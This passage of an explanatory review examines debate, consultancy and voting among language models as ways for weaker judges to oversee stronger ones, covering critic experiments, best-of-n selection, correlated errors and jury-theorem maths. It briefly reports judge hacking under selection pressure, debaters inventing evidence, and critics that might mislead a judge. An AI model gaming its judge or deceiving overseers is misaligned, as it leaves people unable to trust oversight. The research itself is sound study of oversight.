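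The researchers now say that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping" the critic, which is hard to reconcile with the high checking rates they reported in May. The recall figures don't settle how much the judges rely on the critic. A judge that copied the critic every time would score 1 in the first column and 0 in the second, and none of these judges does. Critics also tend to be wrong on harder questions, where the judge would do worse anyway, so copying may not explain all of the fall from the first column to the second. The size of the fall doesn't separate judges that check the critique from judges that repeat it, because the pair that gained most from debate has the largest fall and a pair that gained nothing has the smallest.

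Comparing the judge's verdict with the critic's also shows what the judge contributes. The table below gives plain accuracy, calculated from the error counts in the May experiments.

| Debaters / judge | Judge, answer alone | Critic's own verdict | Judge, answer and critique | Judge, full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash, logic | 76% | 91% | 91% | 92% |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5, logic | 63% | 78% | 80% | 81% |
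| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B, code | 78% | 89% | 89% | 88% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B, code | 83% | 80% | 82% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | 75% | 76% | 77% | 78% |

In the first three rows, the critic was far more accurate than the judge working from the answer alone, and the judge's accuracy rose to the critic's level. In the last two, the judge had little or nothing to gain. Someone who trusted the critic could therefore have used its verdict directly, without a judge. The reason to have a judge is that the critic is as hard to check as the generator, but a critic that tried to mislead the judge might have lowered its accuracy by just as much.

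These judges are all models, and people may make better use of a debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the contrast stated in its title.

### What the rebuttals added

Once the judge had seen the critique, the later speeches made little difference. For the three pairings that benefited in May, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches on 94% to 99% of the problems. In the June table, rebuttals raised macro-F1 in four rows and lowered it in four. The largest change was a drop of 0.05, for the smallest judge on mathematics.

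That judge, Qwen3-4B, was also the easiest to sway on code. Adding the rebuttals changed 104 of its 988 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection, but its error rate changed by only 0.2 points. The generator's rebuttals were about as likely to overturn a correct rejection as a mistaken one. For the larger Qwen pair, the extra speeches roughly doubled the tokens used per problem, from 30,600 to 60,300.

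The rules may explain some of this. The critic writes out its reasons before the speeches begin, so its best argument is usually already in the critique. It also can't change sides afterwards, even if the generator refutes it. In one logic puzzle, the critic rejected a correct grid because it had misread a 6 as a 7. The generator quoted the row, and the critic repeated its claim. A rebuttal might be worth more if the critic could withdraw its objection.

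### Objections to the comparison

One commenter on the post, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, worried that macro-F1 favours debate. Consultancy makes judges agree more often, and lopsided verdicts score lower on macro-F1 even when they are no less informed. If half the answers are right, a judge that guesses scores 0.50 when it accepts half of them and about 0.40 when it accepts 90%.

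Elasky and colleagues accepted that this was a flaw in the preprint, but their tests show that the choice of metric doesn't explain the result. For the larger Qwen pair on code, the judge accepted 79.0% of answers in debate and 86.4% in consultancy. Random judges with those acceptance rates would differ by about 0.01, while the real gap was 0.14. They also calculated balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, which is 50% for any judge that guesses. Debate beat consultancy on this measure by 14.0 points for Gemini and 13.1 for Opus. The lead was 14.3 points on code and 6.3 on mathematics for the larger Qwen pair, and 5.8 for gpt-oss on mathematics. The other three differences ranged from −0.7 to 2.3 points and were not significant.

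The same commenter objected that a critic free to agree with the generator is not an adversary, and that the set-up is closer to an elaborate grader than to debate. The authors agreed that it is not adversarial and plan to train models on both this game and a zero-sum one. Until then, the objection limits what we can conclude about oversight from the results, because the critics had no reason to deceive the judge. Another commenter noted that the judge and critic always came from the same model family and might miss the same errors.

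The authors themselves found another problem, this time with their original prompt, which told the judge to distrust the generator's defence and look for a failing input of its own. In one debate, both debaters correctly said that a program worked, but the judge invented a bug that the line above the supposed error plainly ruled out. They then reran the larger Qwen pair's code debates with a simpler prompt, and also with the 122B model as judge.

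| Judge | Prompt | Answer alone | Consultancy | Answer and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B | Original | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| 35B | Simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| 122B | Original | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.847 | 0.837 |
| 122B | Simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.839 |

The simpler prompt cut debate's lead over consultancy on code from 0.14 to 0.07, so about half of the original lead came from the original prompt, which made the judge do worse when it had no critic. Combining the simpler prompt with the stronger judge reduced the lead to 0.02, which was no longer significant. For gpt-oss, however, the simpler prompt lowered the score in every format, partly because the judge returned unreadable verdicts more often.

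### Debaters with assigned sides

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of requiring debaters to disagree. The task was to decide whether an older model's response contained a mistake. In competitive debate, the two debaters argued for opposite verdicts. In collaborative debate, the prompts asked them to supply missing evidence and concede good points, and a program checked their quotations. The judge was the same model as the first debater, so it was no weaker than that debater.

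Chen and colleagues scored the results with F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall. GPT-4o-mini scored 82.2 alone. When it both debated DeepSeek-R1 and judged the debate, it scored 24.9 in competitive debate and 82.1 in collaborative debate. The competitive transcripts contained more invented evidence and overconfident claims.

F2 makes the gap look larger than a balanced measure would. On one of the three tasks, checking machine-written maths problems, the reported F1 and F2 scores imply that the competitive judge caught about 34% of the mistakes and that 88% of its reports were correct. The collaborative judge caught 97%, and 72% of its reports were correct. Competition had made the judge lenient, like the judges in consultancy that accepted too many wrong answers.

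The competitive results also depended heavily on which model spoke first and judged. When GPT-4o-mini debated Llama 3.1 70B, the score was 56.4 with GPT-4o-mini in both roles and 80.2 with Llama in both. The collaborative score was about 86 either way. Over ten runs with GPT-4o-mini speaking first and judging, collaborative debate beat the better of the two models working alone by 2.6 points.

The paper explains these results with a game in which debaters can say anything without penalty. If both debaters care only about winning, they may settle into speeches that carry no information about the truth, and the judge can do no better than ignore them. This is a sound warning, but the paper ranks the protocols by comparing the worst such outcome for competitive debate with the best outcomes for the others. It also assumes that collaborative debaters want to inform the judge, which an overseer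 can't take for granted.

### Choosing the best of many answers

Elasky and colleagues judged answers as the generator first wrote them, before any training or selection to please the judge. In an earlier experiment, Elasky and Nakasako (2026) found a hint that such training or selection changes the value of debate. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of their 16 conditions. But in one set of logic puzzles, the judge's accuracy in debate rose from 72.6% to 80.1% when each debater picked the best of four draft speeches, while the same method in consultancy lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 75.0%.

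In a 2026 research note, Arcadia Alignment applied selection to the answers themselves, as a cheap substitute for training:

1. The generator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes 50 solutions to each question. A critic writes 50 critiques of each solution, and the generator writes 20 rebuttals to each critique.
2. A weaker judge reads an exchange and answers yes or no to whether the solution is correct. The probability it gives to "yes" is the score.
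3. Each solution's score is its average over the critiques. A stronger critic gives more weight to the critiques that lower the score most.
4. The procedure draws *n* solutions at random, keeps the one with the highest score and checks whether it is really correct.

If all N solutions have different scores, the chance of keeping the one ranked k from the bottom is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the top-ranked solution has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% under random selection. Raising n up to 20 therefore gradually increases the pressure on the judge.

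Without a critic, this pressure led to judge hacking on programming problems. The judge approved the selected solutions more often, but fewer of them were correct. On ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on programming problems and on proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and the puzzles, but on the Lean proofs it lowered accuracy and made the judge more likely to approve.

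On programming and puzzles, debate did better than a generator allowed the same amount of extra thinking, so longer transcripts don't explain the gains there. On the Lean proofs, the extra thinking did better than debate.

The experiments were small because each question cost about $500 in calls to Sonnet. The main experiment used 28 questions chosen because Sonnet usually failed them, including ten programming problems. A second set of 30 questions, drawn at random from those that Sonnet solved only some of the time, showed similar trends. Selecting stronger critiques or rebuttals, rather than using average ones, made no significant difference overall. Arcadia Alignment says the sample is too small for broad conclusions.

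One of its examples shows that a judge may reach a correct ruling with little checking. The program used a formula for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a branching tree. A critique that found no failing case left the judge 59% confident in the program. A stronger critique used the case of two branches of length one, where it said the correct answer was 4 and the formula gave 6, and the judge's confidence dropped to zero. The formula is wrong in that case, but the critique's answer is also wrong. The correct answer is 5, because the walk's first step reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes four more steps on average.

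### Why the two results differ

Both groups found that a critique can help a weak judge. They disagree about the rebuttal, and several differences between the experiments could explain why.

The most likely explanation is the critic's freedom to agree. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the judge can learn a good deal from the critic's stance alone, because a capable critic usually endorses right answers. Arcadia Alignment's prompts forbid the critic to concede, so it attacks right and wrong solutions alike and the judge learns nothing from its stance. A rebuttal is then useful because someone has to show which attacks are false. The debaters also worked without hidden reasoning, and their critiques often went through several mistaken objections before reaching a real one.

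The groups also measured different things. A rebuttal that raises the judge's confidence from 60% to 80% can change which of 50 solutions ranks highest, but it leaves a yes-or-no verdict unchanged and so would not affect macro-F1. There was also less judge hacking for a rebuttal to prevent when the answers had not been selected to please the judge. Debate during reinforcement learning, where the pressure to please the judge is stronger, gives some support to this explanation. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, adding a rebuttal helped more when the judge was weaker.

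Averaging may also account for part of the benefit. Elasky and colleagues' judge read one critique of each answer, while Arcadia Alignment averaged the judge's scores over as many as 50 critiques, each with up to 20 rebuttals. In a comment on the note, one of the researchers reports that averaging over ordinary critiques had a large effect. Picking the harshest critiques added little, except on programming problems with rebuttals.

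*quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* gives similar evidence from a new version of the 2018 pixel game. As the agent got better at exploiting a fixed judge, consultancy became less accurate at picking the right class for an image, while debate stayed about as accurate. But debate was never more than 2.9% better than averaging the judge's opinion over random views of the image. When the judge could learn from the games, debate and consultancy did about equally well. Some of the apparent benefit of argument may therefore come from asking an unreliable judge many times. An experimenter could measure how much by giving the judge the same number of readings with and without a critic, and by testing the critic both when it may agree and when it must attack.

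## Settling disagreements by vote or consensus

Many debates end in a vote, which often accounts for most of the improvement from debate. Voting helps only if the agents make different mistakes. The same condition applies to averaging many readings by an unreliable judge, whose mistakes must vary from one reading to the next.

The classical argument for voting is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose voters choose between two answers, each voter is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, so one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely. If p is above 0.5, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the (odd) number of voters grows. If p is below 0.5, that probability falls toward 0.

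Five voters reach the right answer when three, four or all five of them are right, which happens with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

If five voters are each right independently with probability 0.6, the probabilities that exactly three, four or five of them are right are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the majority is right with probability 0.683. If each voter is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right with probability 0.317, which is worse than a single voter.

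### When voters share their mistakes

Let e be each voter's error rate, and let ρ be the correlation between two voters' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the voters are always wrong on the same questions. The share of K voters who are wrong varies from question to question, with variance

(1/K)·e(1 − e)·[1 + (K − 1)ρ].

When this variance is small, the share stays close to e on almost every question. If e is 0.4, the wrong voters are then nearly always a minority. A large variance means that on some questions most of the voters are wrong together. With e at 0.4, the formula gives these values:

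| ρ | Variance, 5 voters | Variance, 50 voters | Independent votes that 50 voters are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.099 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.221 | 0.216 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 1 |

The last column gives the number of independent voters that would have the same variance as the committee, K/[1 + (K − 1)ρ]. This number cannot exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.4 a committee of any size is equivalent to at most 2.5 independent voters. At a correlation of 1, the number stays at 1 because every extra voter repeats the first.

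How often the majority is right depends on how often three or more voters fail together, as well as on the variance. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a limit on majority accuracy for voters who all respond to the same hidden difficulty in each question. If each voter is right 60% of the time and their underlying scores have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of voters reaches only 64%. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports an extreme real case with three language models whose trading signals were right about 60% of the time. A majority of three equally accurate but independent voters would have been right 64.9% of the time, but the models' errors had a correlation of 0.96 and their majority was right 59.9% of the time.

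### How often models fail together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this difference could come from tempting options that mislead even dissimilar models, but models from the same company or with the same architecture did agree more.

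More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company, architecture and size. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy, since two good models often agree because both are right.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel loses when its judges make the same errors. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority label from 100 human annotators served as the right answer. The average error correlation was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. On two further datasets, the panel scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below its best member. When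 all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Human annotators often disagreed on these items, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

A vote can also discard correct answers that some models gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions got a correct answer from at least one of 15 models, but the majority vote scored only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because developers without an answer key may not know which model is best, but a six-point gap is large.

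Voting cannot produce a correct answer if every model is wrong. Chen (2026, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*) found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Correlations between pairs of models had predicted about 2%, so they can understate how often all the models fail together. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

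The usual remedy is to combine models from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this on pairs of models judging whether claims were true. They call it false agreement when both models accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the rate of false agreement is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

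If two models have error rates of 10% and 5%, their false agreement rate is 0.5% when their errors are independent and 5% when the errors overlap completely. Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgments with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but lowered false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, the correlation also fell, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

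Gorbett and colleagues also show how developers can find some shared errors without an answer key. They have two models separately judge a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

Several models from one family can outvote the rest of a panel when they share a mistake. *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes giving each family one vote. Its proof that this works better assumes that every family is right more than half the time.

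### The decision rules

Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared seven rules. Under the four voting rules, several proposed solutions stay in play and the agents choose among them:

- In simple voting, each agent casts one vote.
- In ranked voting, each agent orders the solutions from best to worst, and the one with the best ranks overall wins.
- In approval voting, each agent votes for as many solutions as it likes.
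- In cumulative voting, each agent divides up to 25 points among the solutions.

These rules can give different results. Suppose two agents rank three solutions A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and one ranks them B, A, C. A and C tie under simple voting. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, B wins the ranked vote with 6 points against 5 for A and 4 for C. Being the second choice of four of the five agents would make B a sensible compromise if the group were choosing a restaurant, but it is weaker evidence that B is correct.

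Under the three consensus rules, the agents discuss one shared solution until enough of them accept it. Majority consensus requires more than 50% of the agents, supermajority more than 66%, and unanimity all of them. Kaesberg and colleagues used three agents, so the first two rules both require two agents (66.7%) to accept, and any difference between their scores is probably noise.

Requiring more agreement helps less when the agents make the same mistakes. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied committees that approve or reject cases, using 174,384 votes by 28 models. They modeled error correlations separately for good and bad cases, and showed that shared errors can change how many approvals a committee should require. Their statistical model, fitted to half of the cases, explained 96.7% of the variation in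 committees' losses on the other half, compared with 84.0% for one that assumed errors were independent.

### Matching the rule to the task and the model

Kaesberg and colleagues tested the rules on three knowledge and three reasoning tests. They used Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and the scores below are for the smaller one. The voting average leaves out approval voting, which produced no decision in 59% of cases because the agents tended to approve everything.

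| Test | Type | One model, reasoning step by step | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA | Knowledge | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Reasoning | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA | Reasoning | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR | Reasoning | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

"Voting or Consensus? Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Debate" concludes that consensus works better for knowledge tasks, by 2.8 points on average, and voting for reasoning tasks, by 13.2. The reasoning average comes almost entirely from MuSR and SQuAD 2.0, since voting led by only 0.2 points on StrategyQA. MuSR's murder mysteries have two suspects, so guessing would score about 50%. The score of 28% without voting suggests that many runs failed to name a suspect, and voting may have helped mainly by making the agents pick one. On SQuAD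 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage, voting did better on the answerable questions and consensus on the unanswerable ones.

Discussions averaged 3.38 rounds under voting and 1.42 under consensus, because agents could not vote until they had finished three rounds. The experiment therefore compares procedures that differ in discussion length as well as in decision rule.

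*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that whether voting or consensus worked better depended on the model. Three agents decided whether a statement followed from articles of Japanese law, either by ranked voting or by consensus, which required unanimity or, failing that, a supermajority.

| Model | Best method without debate | Consensus | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 90.0% | 88.6% | 85.2% |
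| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.5% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1% | 64.5% | 68.5% |

Both larger models did better with consensus than with voting, while both smaller ones did better with voting. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that small models accept one another's reasoning too readily, while larger ones use the discussion to find errors. This is plausible, but four models are weak evidence for a rule about size. The test had only 264 questions, and Qwen3-8B answered only about six more correctly with voting than with consensus. Kaesberg and colleagues also found the opposite for their 8-billion-parameter model, which did better with consensus on all three knowledge tests.

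Whether to debate at all mattered more than which rule was used. With Llama, both rules did worse than a single agent, and with Qwen3-32B, both did worse than a vote among three separate answers from that model. That vote was also a weak baseline, because Nguyen and colleagues sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.1, where a model's answers barely vary.

### Panels and debates among small judges

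*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested voting and debate among judges. Sixteen small models, with up to 14 billion parameters, judged whether answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning were correct. The judges could see the reference answer, and each set-up produced 64,824 judgments.

The best single judge, Phi-4, scored 89.55%. Laddha and colleagues then formed all ten possible panels of three from the top five judges. The panels scored between 88.82% and 89.61%, and seven of the ten scored below Phi-4 alone. The best of the ten panels beat Phi-4 by only 0.06 points, or about 39 judgments, which is no evidence that voting helped.

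Laddha and colleagues attribute this to shared mistakes, but the scoring may also be responsible. The five top judges all scored between 79.4% and 79.7% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, although they only had to compare an answer with the reference. Such similar scores on an easy comparison suggest that the program that set the correct verdicts may have been wrong on many items. If so, good judges would all appear to make the same mistakes, and no panel could score higher.

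In the debates, three agents gave separate verdicts, then criticised one another's reasoning and revised their own for up to five rounds. They stopped once they agreed, and a majority vote settled any remaining disagreement. No debate beat its strongest member:

| Debaters | Strongest member alone | Debate | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B | 87.81% | 84.52% | −3.29 |
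| Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.96% | 83.89% | −2.07 |
| Three copies of Qwen3-4B | 87.81% | 87.04% | −0.77 |
| Three copies of Phi-4-mini | 87.61% | 86.92% | −0.69 |
| Three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79.91% | 78.01% | −1.90 |
| Three copies of Qwen3-0.6B | 76.37% | 75.59% | −0.78 |
| Three copies of Llama-3.2-1B | 65.53% | 62.96% | −2.57 |

The two mixed groups beat the average of their members' solo scores by about one point each, but the groups of identical models did not beat theirs. Laddha and colleagues didn't report a plain vote among the same debaters, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from the discussion.

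Their error analysis suggests that the discussion caused the loss. When the three copies of Qwen3-4B disagreed at the start, incorrect peers swayed the correct agent in 35% to 40% of cases. A correct agent facing two opponents tended to doubt its verdict when instructed to reconsider. Laddha and colleagues don't report how often a wrong agent changed to the right verdict, but the small overall loss suggests that this happened nearly as often as the reverse.

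Adding reviewers to a generator also improves accuracy only slightly. In *DIANOIA* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), going from one reviewer to three raised accuracy on short programming tasks from 84.6% to 85.8% and used about 2.6 times as many tokens. If the reviewers' errors had been independent, accuracy should have risen far more.

### Overturning a wrong majority

If the minority is sometimes right, a system could gain by recognising when. He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, built a classifier for this:

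1. Three models from different companies answer a question separately, then debate for two rounds and say each time whether they have changed their position and why.
2. If the final vote is two to one, the system computes 22 features of the debate, such as how often the agents endorsed each side's reasoning and whether the minority held its position throughout. Eight of the features draw on GPT-4o's assessment of the arguments.
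3. A conventional classifier built from decision trees estimates the probability that the minority is right. The system switches to the minority's answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

The debates covered 1,754 questions from six tests, and 686 ended in a split. The minority was right in 175 of these splits, or 25.5%. The classifier overturned the majority correctly 39 times and wrongly 9 times, which raised accuracy by 1.71 percentage points. When GPT-4o read the debates and ruled on them directly, it overturned the majority correctly 70 times and wrongly 94 times, and accuracy fell by 1.37 percentage points.

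He et al. conclude that a language model is a poor arbiter because it shares the debaters' blind spots. But the classifier was trained on splits with known answers and had thresholds that made it cautious, while GPT-4o had neither and had to decide every split. The scoring also counts every switch to a wrong answer as a loss, even when the answer it replaced was also wrong. GPT-4o may therefore have done less harm than reported.

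The classifier's own reported gain is probably too high. He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each test using the same predictions they used to measure the gain, and one test had only 33 splits. A single threshold for all six tests gave a gain of 1.08 points, but they also chose that threshold after seeing the results.

### Weighting votes by confidence

A simpler idea is to give confident agents more weight. Suppose two agents say the pencil box from the earlier example holds 60, each with 55% confidence, and a third says 28 with 95% confidence. Adding the confidences favors 60, by 1.10 to 0.95. But if one of the two answers must be right, the agents' errors are independent and their confidences are accurate, the correct method is to multiply the odds. The third agent gives odds of 19 to 1 for 28, and the other two together give about 1.5 to 1 for 60, so 28 has about a 93% chance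 of being right. Some systems also combine weighting with discussion. In ReConcile, an earlier design that Kaesberg and colleagues describe, agents refine their answers and the system weights their votes by confidence until they agree.

All this works only if confident answers are more likely to be correct, and the evidence for that is modest. In *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026), two agents argued about how to score essays, and the researchers measured confidence by the probability the model gave to each word it wrote. Confidence correlated with another model's ratings of the reasoning at an average of 0.34 for the agent that made the case and 0.18 for the agent that criticised it.

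Confidence also helped to flag severe failures, such as invented evidence, with an AUROC of 0.80 for the first agent and 0.63 for the critic. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure receives a higher warning score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing would give 0.5. Both figures are optimistic because they are the best from many ways of summarising confidence. Keramati and colleagues also didn't test whether confidence predicted correct final scores. Still, the results give little reason to trust an objection more because the critic is confident in it.

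Gorbett and colleagues tested whether probes could identify false claims among those that two models had both accepted. A score based on the probes' confidence separated false claims from true ones with an AUROC of 0.77 on familiar datasets, but 0.64 to 0.66 on unfamiliar ones.

Weighting models by their past accuracy doesn't solve the problem either. In Kohli's experiments, weighting by accuracy and a standard statistical method for combining unreliable labels closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters, even when the weights were set using the correct answers.

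### When few answers match

A vote count requires answers that match. Multiple-choice letters match exactly and numbers usually can, but two programs or reports almost never do.

When a question has one short answer but many possible mistakes, voting can select the correct answer even if most voters are wrong. If five independent voters are each right 40% of the time and no two make the same mistake, two correct votes are enough to win. That happens 66.3% of the time, compared with 31.7% when there are only two possible answers and three correct votes are needed. The advantage disappears when voters tend to make the same mistake. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports that models often concentrate on one wrong answer, in which case drawing more samples only reinforces it.

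Open-ended questions also remove lucky guesses. When Chen asked models graduate-level science questions without the multiple-choice options, every model failed on 12.7% of them. A panel of five models graded these answers, so some of the failures may be grading errors.

For longer answers, a system can have agents vote for one of the drafts, as Kaesberg and colleagues did, or group programs that return the same outputs. Agents voting on drafts act as judges, so the vote counts their comparisons of the drafts rather than independent attempts at the question. They have the same trouble recognising a persuasive mistake as a single judge who reads a critique.

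Numerical estimates can be averaged even when none match, but averaging does not remove an error they all share. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested this on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Thirty estimates from a single model were worth only 1.1 to 1.3 independent ones, depending on the conditions. With estimates from different models, the correlation was 0.591, and thirty estimates were worth about 1.65 independent ones.

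## How errors spread when agents read each other's answers

Models can make the same mistake without communicating. When they read each other's answers, an agent can also adopt a mistake that only one of its peers made. This makes the answers in the final vote less independent, so peer debate has to improve individual answers enough to make up for that loss.

### Voting before and after debate

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, measured the effects of voting and debate separately. Five copies of a model answered each question, and a majority vote on those first answers was the baseline. The agents then debated for two, three or five rounds before voting. In decentralised debate, every agent reads every other agent's answer. In sparse debate, each agent reads only some of the others' answers, and in centralised debate, one agent combines the answers in each round. The seven tests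 covered arithmetic, GSM8K word problems, professional medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, commonsense questions and choosing the more helpful or harmless of two texts.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Decentralised debate, best result | 73.8% | 69.3% |
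| Sparse debate, best result | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Centralised debate, best result | 66.7% | 60.9% |

More discussion usually lowered accuracy. In five of the six combinations of model and layout, accuracy was highest after two rounds and lowest after five.

For Qwen, the vote's lead comes from the 100 arithmetic questions, on which the vote scored 99% and decentralised debate 76%. Over the other six tests, the vote averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. For Llama, the vote still leads by about two points without arithmetic. Among larger models, the best debate came within half a point of the vote on both tests with Qwen2.5-32B, and within about a point on all four tests with GPT-4.

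Whether debate beats voting also depends on how the scoring program extracts the agents' final answers. On GSM8K, debate won by 75.3% to 67.0% when Choi and colleagues used the extraction method from Du and colleagues' original work. When they told agents to write the final answer in a fixed format, voting won by 94.0% to 88.7%. Some of the early evidence for peer debate may therefore reflect answers that the scoring program failed to extract.

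### Why the average belief stays the same

To explain their results, Choi and colleagues describe an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. Suppose five agents each have a count of 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one. Each agent's belief in the right answer is 0.6, so it gives that answer 60% of the time. After all five answer, each agent adds the five answers, including its own, to its counts. On average, three answers are right and two are wrong, so the expected counts are 9 and 6, and the expected belief is 9/15, which is still 0.6.

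A particular debate can go either way:

| Right answers among the five | Probability | Belief after the round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 23.0% | 0.53 |
| 3 | 34.6% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 25.9% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 7.8% | 0.73 |

Mathematicians call a process a martingale if its expected next value always equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a series of fair bets. The general proof is short. If an agent's counts add up to S, its belief in the right answer is p, and it reads n answers from agents whose average belief is also p, its expected new belief is

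(pS + pn)/(S + n) = p.

The condition on the average belief holds when identical agents all read one another's answers. It can fail when the agents differ or read only some of the answers.

Debate still affects the vote, because all five agents update on the same answers and then lean toward the same answer. In the example, the vote is right 68.3% of the time on the first answers and 67.5% of the time after one round of debate, although the agents' average accuracy stays the same.

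### Where the theory falls short

An agent in this theory counts its peers' answers and ignores their arguments. If one agent explains that the loose pencils do not come in packs and two peers answer 60 without giving a reason, its answer counts as one vote against two. The conclusion that debate alone cannot help follows almost directly from that assumption.

*Learning from Self-Debate* adds a second update, in which each agent privately assesses what it has read. An agent's belief in the right answer then rises if its assessments favour that answer more than its current belief does. According to *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), Hu and colleagues (2025) start from different assumptions and prove that debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. The mathematics therefore can't settle whether debate helps, because that depends on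 how well real models judge arguments.

The accuracy figures in *Debate or Vote* only partly fit the theory. Over five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy barely changed on medicine or sentence completion, but on formal logic it fell every round, from 49.4% to 40.5%.

These series also appear to begin after the first exchange of answers, so they leave out what may be the largest change. A single Qwen agent scored 81.4% on arithmetic, but the series starts at 54.0%. On GSM8K, the figures are 87.1% and 77.4%. Some of the lost answers may have run past the 512-token limit on responses, but either way the first exchange lowered accuracy in a way that the martingale theory does not predict.

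A more direct test supports the theory over single rounds. Choi and colleagues ran the next round of a sparse debate on formal logic five times from the same point. In all six comparisons, the average accuracy after the round was within about 2.3 points of the accuracy before it.

The paper's general guarantee for voting applies only if the number of agents exceeds K/Δ², where K is the number of possible answers and Δ is the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of the most popular wrong one. If a question has four options, and agents choose the right one 50% of the time and the most popular wrong one 30% of the time, the guarantee requires more than 4/0.2² = 100 agents. Guaranteeing 95% accuracy requires 746 agents. For the guarantee to apply to the five agents used in the experiments, Δ would have to exceed 0.89 on a four-option question.

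A second guarantee covers any number of agents that are each right more than half the time, but it is also loose. For five agents with 60% accuracy, it gives a lower bound of 9.5% on the vote's accuracy, while the exact figure is 68.3%. These guarantees do not explain why small votes did well in the experiments.

### Right answers abandoned

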